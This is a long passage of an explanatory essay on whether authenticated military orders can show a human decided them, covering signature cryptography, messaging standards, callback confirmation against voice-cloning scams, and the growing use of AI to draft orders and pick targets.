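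The authenticator depends on the text, the key and the time, which are the same in both cases. (If the equipment also adds random data, these are unrelated to the author.) The data the battalion receives therefore do not depend on the author, so no check of them, including any invented later, can distinguish the two cases. A stronger cipher does not help, because it makes forgery harder and neither message is a forgery.

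The argument also works with probabilities. Suppose the battalion knows that an AI system works out 40% of its brigade's orders, and that a human and the system would be equally likely to produce this text. A successful check should make the battalion much more confident that the order came from brigade, but the battalion should still put the chance that the system worked out the order at 40%.

More generally, let A be the author, X the text and D everything the battalion receives. If the key, the timing and any random data do not depend on the author, then

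I(A;D) ≤ I(A;X)

The message with its authenticator cannot carry more information about the author than the text alone, however complicated the authenticator is.

Simmons defined authentication, in its broadest sense, as establishing the integrity of information "strictly on the basis of the internal structure of the information itself", whatever its source. He also applied the theory to data that no person had composed. In the early 1970s, Sandia needed to authenticate readings from seismic stations that would check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on nuclear tests. In one design, a device in the borehole with the sensor enciphers the readings under a secret key and destroys the key if anyone tampers with the device. A valid message shows that the readings came from the device. The same mathematics applies to a commander's orders, so a valid order cannot by itself show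 that a human was involved.

Simmons wrote that even in schemes where an independent arbiter settles disputes, the arbiter "can never say that the transmitter did send the message", only that the transmitter could have sent it under the agreed rules. Designers can make the chance that someone else sent it as small as they like, but that probability concerns who has the key.

The argument covers only the data the recipient checks. The brigade may have records of who wrote the order, and the battalion could call the commander and ask why he chose the ridge.

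### Two exceptions

The argument fails if the text contains clues about who wrote it. SOE's head of codes had such a clue in the suspiciously error-free messages from the Netherlands, and an AI system's orders might contain one too. If a certain phrase appears in 30% of the system's orders and 10% of human ones, finding it triples the odds that the system wrote the order. A battalion that had put the probability of this at 40% should raise it to about 67%.

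Military orders offer few clues of this sort. Standard formats leave little room for style, and grid references leave none. The captain may rewrite the text, or the system may have learned to write from the staff's own orders. A clue can also mislead, since officers who work with an AI system every day may start to write like it. Timing could also be a clue, for example if a headquarters sent fifty detailed orders within a minute, but the staff could easily spread them out.

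The other exception is a key that only a human act can operate. An AI system that cannot perform the act cannot send a valid message alone. *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1990) describes a card with its own keypad, display and clock. The user puts the card into a workstation, which proves its identity to the card. The card's display then confirms the workstation's identity and prompts the user for a secret number. The user types the number on the card's keypad, so the workstation never sees it. The card signs nothing until it receives the correct number, which Abadi and colleagues treat as a sign that the genuine user is present.

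The card signs a certificate that allows the workstation to act for the user for a limited time, such as an hour. During that time, software on the workstation can make requests in the user's name without further human action. The exception would cover an order only if the key required a new human act for each order.

The person would also have to see what they were approving on a screen that the drafting software could not alter. Abadi and colleagues expected practical cards to give up some of these protections, because no card on sale had them all. Without a keypad on the card, users would have to enter their secret number at the workstation, which could then reuse it. To prevent this, one design has the card display a random number, which the user changes into the secret number by pressing keys for "add one" and "next digit", so the workstation sees only the changes. But in another of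 their designs, the card signs whatever the workstation gives it, and other computers accept the signature only with a certificate from a separate trusted machine.

Engineers have since tried to build on both exceptions. Even a perfect card of this kind would show only that a person had acted, and that person might have approved an AI system's order after a glance at the screen. Similarly, the two officers at Delta One would have turned the launch keys without choosing the targets.

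## Digital signatures on military messages, 1990s to 2026

When a brigade and a battalion share a code table, either can produce a valid authenticator, so neither can prove to an investigator that the other sent a message. Shared secrets are also a burden to distribute, as Boak found with one-time code books.

Digital signatures, which the American forces began using in formal messages in the 1990s, help with both problems. Each station has a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. The station signs messages with its private key, and recipients need only the public key to check the signature, so 100 stations need 100 private keys and a shared list of public ones.

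### How a signature works

The sender's computer first reduces the message to a number of fixed length, the hash, and then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient's computer hashes the text it has received, uses the public key to recover a hash from the signature, and compares the two. (This is how RSA works, one of the oldest methods. Newer ones use different arithmetic to the same end.)

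A toy version fits on paper. Suppose brigade orders HOLD RIDGE. To get the hash, add up the letters' positions in the alphabet, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The letters add up to 82, so the hash is 16. Brigade's private key is 7 and its public key is 3, and for a hash *h* and signature *s* the rules are

sign: s = h⁷ mod 33

check: s³ mod 33 = h

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Brigade raises 16 to the seventh power, gets a remainder of 25, and sends the order with the signature 25. The battalion adds up the letters and gets 16. It then cubes 25, which gives 15,625, and the remainder is again 16. The signature is valid.

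If an enemy changes HOLD to TAKE on the way, the letters add up to 80 and the hash becomes 14, but the signature still gives 16, so the check fails. The altered order would need the signature 20. In the toy version, the enemy could find this by trying every number up to 32, or by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and working out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, which makes both methods hopeless on ordinary computers.

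Another flaw in the toy hash is that CLEAR RIDGE also adds up to 82, so the enemy could replace HOLD with CLEAR and the old signature would still be valid. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, gives a 256-bit number, and changing one letter of the message changes about half the bits. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Certificates and stolen keys

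This arithmetic does not prove that the public key belongs to brigade. An enemy could generate a key pair, announce the public key as brigade's and sign whatever he liked. The battalion therefore needs a certificate, a short document stating that a public key belongs to a particular person or headquarters until a stated date. A certificate authority, an office the army trusts to check identities, signs the certificate. The battalion's computer checks that signature too, and may have to follow a chain of certificates until it reaches an authority whose public key the army installed in advance.

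If someone steals a private key, the certificate still looks valid. The authority has to revoke it by adding its serial number to a published list, and the recipient has to check the latest list or ask the authority's server. If the authority issues a list every 24 hours and a colonel reports a stolen card six hours after the theft, the thief's orders could pass as genuine for up to 30 hours.

A unit that has lost its network connection cannot confirm that a certificate is still good, so it must either reject the order or risk accepting one signed by a thief. Revocation also depends on someone admitting that the key has been lost, and the British were slow to admit that the Germans had the codes of British agents in the Netherlands.

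### Formal messages and personal mail

The American forces treat an order and an officer's email as different kinds of communication. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The Defense Message System and Associated Legacy Message Processing Systems* (2010) defines an organizational message as one that directs action, commits resources, makes a formal request or states a command's position. A designated official must approve it, and it must be traceable, and signed and encrypted from the moment of release. An individual message is working correspondence that neither commits nor directs an organization, so it needs less protection and goes by ordinary email. A major's email asking whether a bridge will bear a tank is an individual message, even if the order to cross, which is organizational, depends on the answer.

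The Defense Message System (DMS), which carried organizational messages, fully replaced AUTODIN, the older network for formal messages, on 15 September 2000. According to Nextgov's *DMS officially replaces Autodin* (2000), DMS cost $1.6 billion, served more than 250 locations and carried over a million messages that August.

In the original design every user had to carry and maintain a FORTEZZA card, a device that held the user's keys. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called this cumbersome, and by 2010 the military had moved the cryptographic work from users' workstations to servers. To release an order, an officer logged in to a server through a web page or mail program. The server looked up what that officer was allowed to send, then signed and encrypted the order.

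A battalion that checked the signature on such an order could learn which server had signed it, but had to trust that the server had identified the officer correctly, much as a missile crew trusts that the war room has identified the president. Later American arrangements seem to have required the same trust. DISA's *Network Services*, a catalogue page from the agency that runs the military's shared networks, listed the messaging service in 2012 as "formerly known as DMS". It described signatures between the message-handling systems of the armed services and commands. DISA's *Organizational Messaging Service* promised delivery of the most urgent messages within three minutes and a guarantee of their integrity, but a guarantee between two handling systems does not cover what happens before a message reaches the first one.

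Mazezka (2007), in *New official Air Force message system coming*, reported that DMS, the formal system, could let spam and junk mail through along with official messages, and that the Air Force planned to switch off its organizational mailboxes.

Personal email, meanwhile, came to depend on smart cards. American defence personnel have a Common Access Card, an identity card with a chip that can sign email. The credentials on these cards can only show that someone had the card and knew its PIN, so the U.S. Army's *Army completes migration to DOD Enterprise Email* goes too far when it says that they "guarantee the identity of all DOD personnel". According to DISA, the email directory contained 4.5 million cardholders by 2022, essentially the entire department.

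An important order may carry weaker evidence about the person behind it than a routine email does. A colonel's email to a colleague may carry a signature from the colonel's own card, while an order that commits a whole brigade may carry one from a server. A server's signature makes sense for orders because the battalion mainly needs to know that brigade has ordered it to move, and brigade's authority does not lapse when one colonel goes off duty and another takes over.

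### Signatures between allies

The allied standards for formal military messages are NATO's STANAG 4406 and the closely related ACP 123, which the five countries of the Combined Communications-Electronics Board share. Isode's *Military Messaging (MMHS) over SMTP*, a paper from a company that sells military messaging software, dates their editions to 2005 and 2009 and lists digital signatures among the main improvements over the older standard, ACP 127. It says the messages pass mainly between roles and organizations rather than individuals. NATO's *Military Message Handling System (MMHS)* (2006) has separate annexes on security. Another NATO standard, *Profile for the Use of the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (2008), covers how to add cryptographic services with S/MIME, the usual format for signed email.

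When a message crosses a national border, its signature may come from a gateway rather than the sender. Isode's *ACP145* explains the rules for exchanges between nations, which require every message to be signed. Every user could sign to the shared standard, but Isode expects most countries to find that awkward. Instead, a gateway at the edge of the national network signs outgoing messages as itself. The gateway on the other side verifies the signature and usually removes it before passing the message on.

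A Canadian battalion that receives an order from a British brigade may have no British signature to check. In that case, a Canadian gateway has already checked a signature made by a British gateway, not by the brigade. Operators can also set Isode's gateway to record a failed signature and continue processing the message instead of rejecting it.

Gateways have to do this partly because even a small change to signed content invalidates the signature. *Registration of Military Message Handling System (MMHS) Header Fields* (Melnikov and Lunt, 2012) describes how to convert messages between the military format and Internet email. If the sender has signed the header fields, the conversion breaks the signature, even though the order still means the same thing. The gateway can sign the converted version, but the recipient can no longer verify that the original sender produced the message.

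### Whether the drafter's name arrives

The paper form in the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's rules has the drafter's name, rank, branch and telephone number near the releasing officer's signature. According to Isode's *Draft, Review and Release*, an operator in the communications centre then checked the authorization and transmitted the message. The handwritten signature was for the operator, and a teleprinter could not send it to the recipient.

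Electronic formats have made little difference to this. Melnikov and Lunt list 14 military header fields, for details such as the message's urgency, its topic and whether it belongs to an exercise. One field records when the releasing officer released the message or when someone submitted it for transmission. It has no place for the officer's name, and none of the 14 fields is for the drafter's name.

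In Isode's software, the drafter sends the proposed order to the releasing officer inside a second message, which can also carry reviewers' comments. The officer sees the order exactly as it will go out and can reject or release it. After release, only the order itself goes to the recipients. The headquarters can keep a record of who drafted the order and who objected to it, but the battalion does not receive it.

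More than one person may use the account that releases an order. Isode attaches each mailbox to a role, such as chief engineer, which several people can fill, for instance on different shifts. If the signing key belongs to the role, the signature identifies only the role, and the recipient has to ask who was on duty.

Some messages include a name. Semper Admin Portal's *Naval Correspondence Messages*, a guide to Marine Corps practice, lists a missing contact line as a common mistake because that line identifies the responsible officer. A recipient with doubts then knows whom to call, but that officer may not have written the message or worked out what it should say.

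*Message Authorizing Email Header Field and Its Use* (Melnikov, 2016) describes a procedure that comes closer to identifying the drafter. One user composes the message, one or more others authorize its release, and a header field records the authorization. The sender and the reviewer can both sign, and the recipient can verify each signature. An army that required both signatures could show the battalion that a captain's key had signed the draft and a colonel's had signed the approval. Both signatures are optional, though, and the captain's would look the same if he had pasted in text from an AI system.

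### Four gaps between a signature and a decision

A brigade commander may not have decided on an order that was signed with their personal card, even if no gateway interferes and the battalion checks the signature, the certificate and the latest revocation list.

Someone other than the card's owner may have used it to sign. A thief would also need the PIN, and a commander who notices the card is missing will probably report it. Lending is harder to catch. A colonel about to board a helicopter might leave the card and PIN with a captain so that routine orders can go out on time. Since the card wasn't stolen, nobody reports it, and the certificate authority has no reason to revoke the certificate. If the captain then signs an order that isn't routine, the battalion will see the colonel's valid signature. A role account makes this kind of sharing official, which is more honest, but the recipient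 still can't tell who signed.

The computer may show the commander one text and have the card sign another. The card typically receives only the hash, and nobody can tell from 256 bits whether they stand for HOLD or TAKE. The commander reads the order on the screen, enters the PIN and relies on the software to send the card the matching hash. If an enemy has tampered with that software, the commander could approve HOLD RIDGE and the battalion could receive TAKE RIDGE with a valid signature. One possible remedy is to display the order on a screen that the workstation cannot control.

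A milder version of this problem can occur without tampering with the commander's computer. A signature may cover a message's text but not its header, and one of the header fields in Melnikov and Lunt's list marks the message as an exercise or an operation. If that field is unprotected, an enemy who controls part of the route could make an exercise order look like a real one without changing the signed text. Melnikov and Lunt recommend protecting the header fields too, which a mail server can do by adding its own signature.

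Software may also sign a message without anyone deciding to sign it. Some programs remember a PIN for the rest of the session so that the user doesn't have to retype it for every message. A signing server signs whatever an authorized account submits. Isode lets administrators set a role to "Always Send Directly", so its messages need no releasing officer. This is sensible for routine traffic, but a script or an AI agent logged in to such an account could obtain the same signature as the officer. Giving AI agents separate keys would help only if they could not use the officer's.

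Finally, the commander may sign without reading. A 6,000-word order, including attachments, takes about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A releasing officer with 20 such orders in a day would need more than eight hours to read them all, and will probably skim most of them and trust the staff. Isode's format similarly lets reviewers reply that they have not reviewed a draft. The format treats this reply as "no objection" but not as formal approval, and the battalion does not see the difference.

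Better equipment can narrow the first three gaps. A fingerprint reader makes a card harder to lend, and a card that requires a PIN for every signature makes automatic signing harder. It is much less clear what equipment could do about a tired officer who looks at the right text on a secure screen and signs it without taking it in.

### What non-repudiation means

The Joint Chiefs require organizational messages to provide for non-repudiation. In a brochure for its fiftieth anniversary, NSA defined this as assurance that a party to a transaction "cannot later deny it". No technology can literally do that, since a commander can always deny having sent an order. A signature provides evidence, which an outsider can check, that someone or something used a particular private key.

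A digital signature is still an advance on a shared code table. If brigade denied an order that carried two letters from a table, an investigator would have to consider whether the battalion's own operator had made it up. With a digital signature, the investigator can rule that out unless the battalion had obtained brigade's private key.

Whether the evidence settles a dispute is a legal question. European Union law gives the most strictly regulated kind of electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. But people can contest handwritten signatures by arguing that someone forged them or obtained them by fraud or threats. A commander could argue that a captain had the card, or that the screen showed a different text. A court would then want to hear from the captain and examine the computer, as well as consider the mathematical evidence.

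A commander who regretted an order could report the signing card stolen and claim that the thief signed the order. The time in the message would not disprove this, because whoever signs can set the computer's clock. An independent record showing that the signature existed before the alleged theft would be much stronger evidence.

If a server signs an order, the headquarters can hardly deny that its system sent it, but the signature does not tie the order to a specific officer. To identify the officer, an investigator would need the server's login records, which the message's signature does not protect from tampering.

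The releasing officer is still responsible. Isode writes that this officer accepts formal responsibility on behalf of the organization and, if necessary, legal responsibility afterwards. The army can discipline an officer for releasing orders unread. Convicting the officer of ordering a war crime would be harder, because the prosecution normally has to show what the accused knew and intended, and a valid signature is weak evidence that the signer knew everything in a long attachment.

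### Quantum computers and ML-DSA

Many current signatures rely on RSA or on a newer method based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both by working out the private key from the public one, much as anyone can get from 33 to 7 in the toy example. An enemy with such a machine could sign as any headquarters whose public key he knew. He could also forge orders with old dates, which would let officers claim that their own genuine signatures from years before were forged, unless someone had kept an independent record of them.

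In August 2024 NIST published standards for signatures that should resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-DSA, is based on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For national security systems, NSA has chosen the strongest version of ML-DSA, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for a strong elliptic-curve signature. Over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second, the ML-DSA signature takes about 15 seconds to send and the elliptic-curve signature about a third of a second. The difference hardly matters on an office network, but it keeps a patrol transmitting for longer when it wants to stay off the air. The ML-DSA signature is also about 30 times as long as an emergency action message, which has about 150 characters.

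On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that one of its models had found. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problems get larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods.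 NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

This advice seems right, because a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, but nobody has shown how it could break ML-DSA. NIST also has a fallback standard, SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions and would remain secure even if all lattice cryptography were broken. Its signatures are longer still, from 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, and would take between 26 seconds and nearly three minutes to send on the same radio link.

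Even a signature that nobody could forge would leave all four gaps open. If officers at a headquarters sign one order in 50 without reading it, about 2% of the orders that arrive with a valid signature will be ones the signing officer did not read. That share is the same whether an enemy's chance of forging a signature is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion.

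## Confirmation over a second channel, 2010s to 2026

A battalion that doubts a signed order can telephone brigade and ask. Security engineers call this out-of-band confirmation, meaning a check with the supposed sender over a separate channel. The patrol leader in Vietnam who sent a runner to district headquarters was doing the same thing more slowly. Such checks matter more now that software can imitate voices, because recognizing the commander's voice on the radio is weaker evidence than it used to be that an order is real.

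### What makes a channel independent

Suppose an enemy controls each of two channels 1 time in 100. If the channels are independent, the chance that he controls both is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

If both channels run through one network, and an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into it, he has the same chance of controlling both channels, so the second check adds almost no protection.

Most pairs of channels fall in between. Suppose that one time in ten, whatever gave the enemy the radio also gives him the telephone, and that otherwise he has a separate 1 in 100 chance of controlling the telephone. He then controls both about 1 time in 920. If the army cuts that separate chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing both falls only to about 1 in 990. The army would gain much more by finding and removing what the two channels share.

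The two channels often share equipment. A radio and a telephone may use the same satellite terminal, or the same key may protect both. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which sets rules for logging in to online services, allows two channels to end at the same device if it does not leak information between them. It bars email as a second channel and restricts use of the public telephone network. It also advises checking whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card or phone company, since a thief who has taken over the number would answer the call. A captured command post is worse, because the enemy then has every radio and telephone in it, and the battalion would have to call a different headquarters, such as division.

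To check a suspicious order, a battalion should take the contact details from a list it received before the order arrived, not from the message itself. Some Marine Corps messages include a line naming the responsible officer, which is convenient for a question about supplies, but a forger can put his own number there.

The recipient should also place the call, because a caller can fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. In May 2026 Deividas Matulionis, chief adviser to Lithuania's president, took a call from someone posing as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Matulionis knew Umerov, and the voice almost convinced him. He thought the callers had imitated it with AI. According to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026), the phone number also seemed correct at first, but only its last four digits were genuine.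 Because the impostor supplied both the voice and the number, neither could confirm the other, though they may have felt like separate checks.

### Official advice on calling back

The FBI gives civilians much the same advice. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) tells people who hear from a supposed official to find that person's number independently and call it. If someone they know well writes from a new number or app, they should check the new details through a platform they have already confirmed. The FBI also warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

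In that campaign, the impostors asked their targets almost immediately to move to an encrypted messaging app. This gave the targets a second channel, but one the impostors had chosen. Even an official's established account does not prove who is writing. In May 2025 the FBI warned that intruders who got into such an account could use it to approach the official's contacts.

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (September 2026) adds that people should never use contact details supplied by the caller. Scammers copy the real phone numbers of government agencies and use AI to appear as officials on video calls, so seeing a face is not enough to confirm who is calling. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about such schemes between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion.

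The NSA, the FBI and the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint information sheet on synthetic media in September 2023. CISA has since moved its announcement (CISA, 2023) to an archive for material that may be out of date.

The FBI still suggests looking for distorted hands and odd delays, and listening to the caller's tone. These clues will probably become less useful as the software improves. Calling a known number should remain more reliable, because it does not depend on how good the imitation is. The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word, which is a simpler version of the Army's code table. The word stops working once an impostor has overheard it.

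### The false Italian defence minister

In early February 2025, people posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and his staff telephoned some of the country's richest business owners. They asked for about €1 million, supposedly to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. According to D'Alessandro (2025), *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*, the scheme came to light when a businessman who was a friend of Crosetto's phoned him to ask why the minister's secretary had wanted the businessman's mobile number. Crosetto thought this absurd but asked his staff, who confirmed that none of them had called.

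Another businessman contacted Crosetto only after speaking to the false minister and wiring a large sum to an account supplied by a false general. Italian police later found and froze nearly €1 million in a foreign account, according to Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025). The friend had reached the real minister before any money moved.

la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025) reports that the gang made the ministry's number appear on its victims' phones. At the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, a supposed secretary wanted the top managers to call back urgently on a Belgian number, where the minister was said to be at a NATO meeting. The company did not fall for it. Had the managers dialled that number, they would have placed the call themselves and still reached the gang.

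It is unclear how much the gang relied on AI. D'Alessandro describes the voice as AI-generated, while la Repubblica reports that investigators were giving that possibility little attention. The friend's call would have worked either way. A brochure from Italy's ministry for universities (MUR, 2026) uses the case to teach people to hang up and call back through official channels.

Crosetto also had to check with his staff before he could be sure. A real secretary might have made the call without telling him, just as a brigade's staff may send an order that its commander has not seen. If the commander says he knows nothing about an order, the battalion should ask him to check with his headquarters before treating it as a forgery.

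A second person can be as misleading as a second phone number. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged fraud of about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* describes the alleged method. A caller using AI to imitate a chief executive's voice would refer an employee to a lawyer for the details. Another member of the group played the lawyer, usually using a real lawyer's name. An employee who searched for the name would probably have found a real lawyer, so calling the law firm's published number would have been a much better check. At a New York investment bank, an employee authorized a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it, for reasons the indictment does not give. These allegations have not been proved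 in court.

On 21 September 2017, a false military order sent by text and Facebook message told the families of American troops in South Korea, along with some civilian employees, to evacuate the peninsula. U.S. Forces Korea denied sending it and, as Army Times (2017) reported, reminded families to confirm any such message with their service member and their unit's evacuation representative, whom they could reach without using anything in the message. Stars and Stripes (2017) reports that news of the hoax spread within an hour and that the command heard of nobody acting on it. This is weaker evidence for calling back than the Italian case, because the reports do not explain how the first recipients recognized the fake.

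### What to ask

NIST used to accept a method in which a user compared a code on two channels and pressed a button to approve. It stopped accepting this method because people were likely to approve without comparing. Attackers exploited this by sending so many requests that a user might approve one just to make them stop. The user must now copy the code from one channel to the other.

A battalion has a similar problem if it asks brigade, "Did you send us an order to move?" A busy duty officer may say yes while thinking of a different order. It is safer to ask brigade to state the destination and time, and compare the answer with the text of the order. The comparison would also expose a grid reference that someone had changed on the way. If the line is not secure, the two sides may have to refer to the order by its number, which confirms only that brigade sent a message with that number.

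### Sending, approval and authorship

If the duty officer finds the order in the log and reads out the correct grid reference, the battalion knows that the order came from brigade and that a known person vouches for it. This rules out most forgeries, including one made with a stolen key. But the duty officer may not know whether the commander saw the order.

To confirm approval, the battalion has to reach the commander or someone who was in the room. This could catch a captain who borrowed the colonel's card, or a program that sent the order from an account with automatic release. But the commander may truthfully say he approved the order even if he approved it along with thirty other orders and remembers none of them.

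The battalion learns more by asking "Did you decide this, and why?", because a commander who has not read the order will usually struggle to explain it. Suppose 10% of orders go out unread, and a commander can convincingly explain 10% of the orders he has not read and 85% of those he has read. A convincing explanation then lowers the chance that the order went out unread from 10% to about 1%.

The same question is much less useful for establishing authorship. An AI system that recommends the ridge can also supply reasons, such as that the ridge overlooks the road and is out of range of enemy mortars. A commander who has read those reasons can repeat them and believe them. Suppose an AI system works out 40% of a brigade's orders, as in the earlier example. If commanders explain its plans convincingly 80% of the time and their own 90% of the time, a convincing explanation only lowers the chance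 that the system worked out the order from 40% to about 37%.

The commander who answers yes is being honest, because he has made the order his own, as commanders have long done with plans from their staff. He may have thought hard before accepting it, or he may have accepted it because the reasons sounded sensible. The battalion could hear the same explanation in either case.

The battalion could ask about something the plan does not cover, such as what to do if the bridge is down. A good answer suggests the commander understands the situation, which is probably what the battalion most needs to know. But it does not show who first thought of the ridge, and a tired commander might answer badly about a plan that was entirely his. The battalion could also ask whether an AI system proposed the plan. An honest commander will say so if he knows, but his staff may have given him the text without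 mentioning where it came from.

The duty officer who answers the telephone may consult the same AI planning system that produced the order. If the officer types the battalion's question into the system and reads out the reply, the order and its confirmation both come from that system, even though the two channels use separate keys. The call may still expose a forger, but it is not an independent check on the system's own mistakes.

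### When calling back costs too much

Confirmation takes time at both ends. If a brigade sends 60 orders a day and each leads to a four-minute call, someone at brigade spends four hours on the telephone. The commander could not take all those calls and still command, so units would have to limit questions about reasons to a few important orders.

Whether a call is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false order could do. Let *q* be the chance that an order is false even though it has passed the first check, *d* the share of false orders that a call would expose, *L* the harm from obeying a false order, and *C* the harm from delaying a genuine one. Calling back is worthwhile if

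q × d × L > (1 − q) × C

If *q* is 1% and *d* is 90%, the call is worth making only if the harm from obeying a false order is at least 110 times the harm from the delay. An order to shell a village could easily meet that test when nothing urgent depends on the shelling. An order to leave a position that enemy artillery is about to hit probably would not, because a few minutes' delay could kill the people it was meant to save. If the enemy controls both channels, *d* is close to zero and the call isn't worth making.

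A call can also put a unit in danger. A patrol under radio silence may reveal its position by transmitting, and an enemy who suspects a patrol is nearby could send it a strange order, hoping it will call to check. A submarine that surfaced to confirm a launch order would take a similar risk. Other units may be out of range or have no working link except the one that carried the order.

Headquarters can send an order over two channels so that a unit that must stay silent can compare the copies without transmitting. If the channels use separate transmitters and keys, an enemy would have to control both channels to pass off a false order. But the unit cannot ask questions, and both copies will contain any mistake headquarters made before sending them.

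Commanders also need to decide in advance what a unit should do if it calls to confirm an order and gets no answer. By jamming the telephone, an enemy could get a forged order carried out if the unit is told to obey anyway, or delay a genuine one if it is told to wait. A sensible compromise might let units carry out orders they can easily reverse, such as a short move, but require confirmation for anything they cannot undo. This would not suit a unit under attack, because waiting may also cause irreversible harm.

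## AI-drafted text inside genuine orders, 2023 to 2026

When a battalion telephones brigade about an order, the order may now contain text that an AI system wrote. It is hard to know how often this happens, because armed forces publish figures on how many people use AI tools but very little on how many orders those tools produce.

The use of AI to draft military orders is only a few years old. In 2023 a volunteer team from Scale AI, a company that works with the Pentagon, tried a large language model on a planning exercise from the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The exercise was to plan activities across a region to deter an adversary. The team wrote in War on the Rocks that, to its knowledge, nobody had used such a model to support military planning before.

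### GenAI.mil and office work

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this growth took six months. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official who put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people by September 2026. About 500,000 of them seemed to use AI nearly every day.

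The published user counts are hard to reconcile. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to believe given the later figure of 500,000. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week as Harper's report, gave a weekly figure higher than the number of people who had supposedly ever used the platform. Officials may have been counting different things.

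None of these figures is a count of orders. The Pentagon introduced the platform mainly for office work, and *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that its version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material below the level of secret. Combat orders are usually classified, so GenAI.mil has probably drafted few of them. It has drafted other official text, though. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes its use for reports to Congress, which go out in the department's name. The Pentagon also plans to put commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, where officers write combat orders.

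In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes from experience as an action officer, one of the staff who handle the Pentagon's daily paperwork. These officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, much as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter thinks that AI could take over much of this work but that agencies lack the guidance to use it widely.

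This is compatible with the user figures, since an officer can use AI to polish a paper every day and still need approval from the same offices. The Pentagon's more ambitious plans are also behind schedule. It missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

### Orders drafted in exercises

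The clearest public example of AI drafting a brigade's orders comes from the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units fight mock battles. Members of a 101st Airborne Division brigade described it for the Modern War Institute. They sent their battalions a complete warning order, an early notice that lets units start preparing, within an hour of receiving their own. A separate AI tool then drafted the mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the order from above requires, but people still had to check the tasks, assumptions and risks. Finally, AI drafted the operations order from a staff transcript in 30 minutes.

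The officers observed that a staff works very differently when it starts with a draft than when it writes from scratch. This is probably true. Starting with a draft saves time, but it may also narrow what the staff thinks about, because someone correcting a draft will spot a wrong grid reference more easily than a missing task.

Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade trained at the same centre in April 2026, told Breaking Defense (2026) that each of his staff sections had its own chatbot, trained on Army doctrine, but that the brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. (The two accounts may describe the same brigade.) Bell's reason was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found a similar weakness in Donovan, a planning tool. Newer models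 may well do better, so this limitation is a weak reason to expect people to keep working out the plans.

Others have already tried AI for the part Bell left to his staff. In a pilot described on the military news site DVIDS, the 41st Field Artillery Brigade used a language model on the secret network to generate options for attacking targets. The Army's research laboratory has an experimental program, COA-GPT, meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

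*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment at the Army's staff college that compared 14 students doing a mission analysis by hand with two students who had AI agents. If two officers can produce what used to take 14, an army will be tempted to assign only two, which would leave 12 fewer people who might notice a mistake.

These are exercises and experiments. There seems to be no public account of an AI agent releasing a combat order on its own. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress in May 2026 that his office was still developing an "agentic" command project with U.S. European Command. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives no details of what the agents would be allowed to do.

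### Maven and the target lists of the Iran war

The best-documented use of AI in real operations is choosing targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and with cutting targeting time "from days into seconds".

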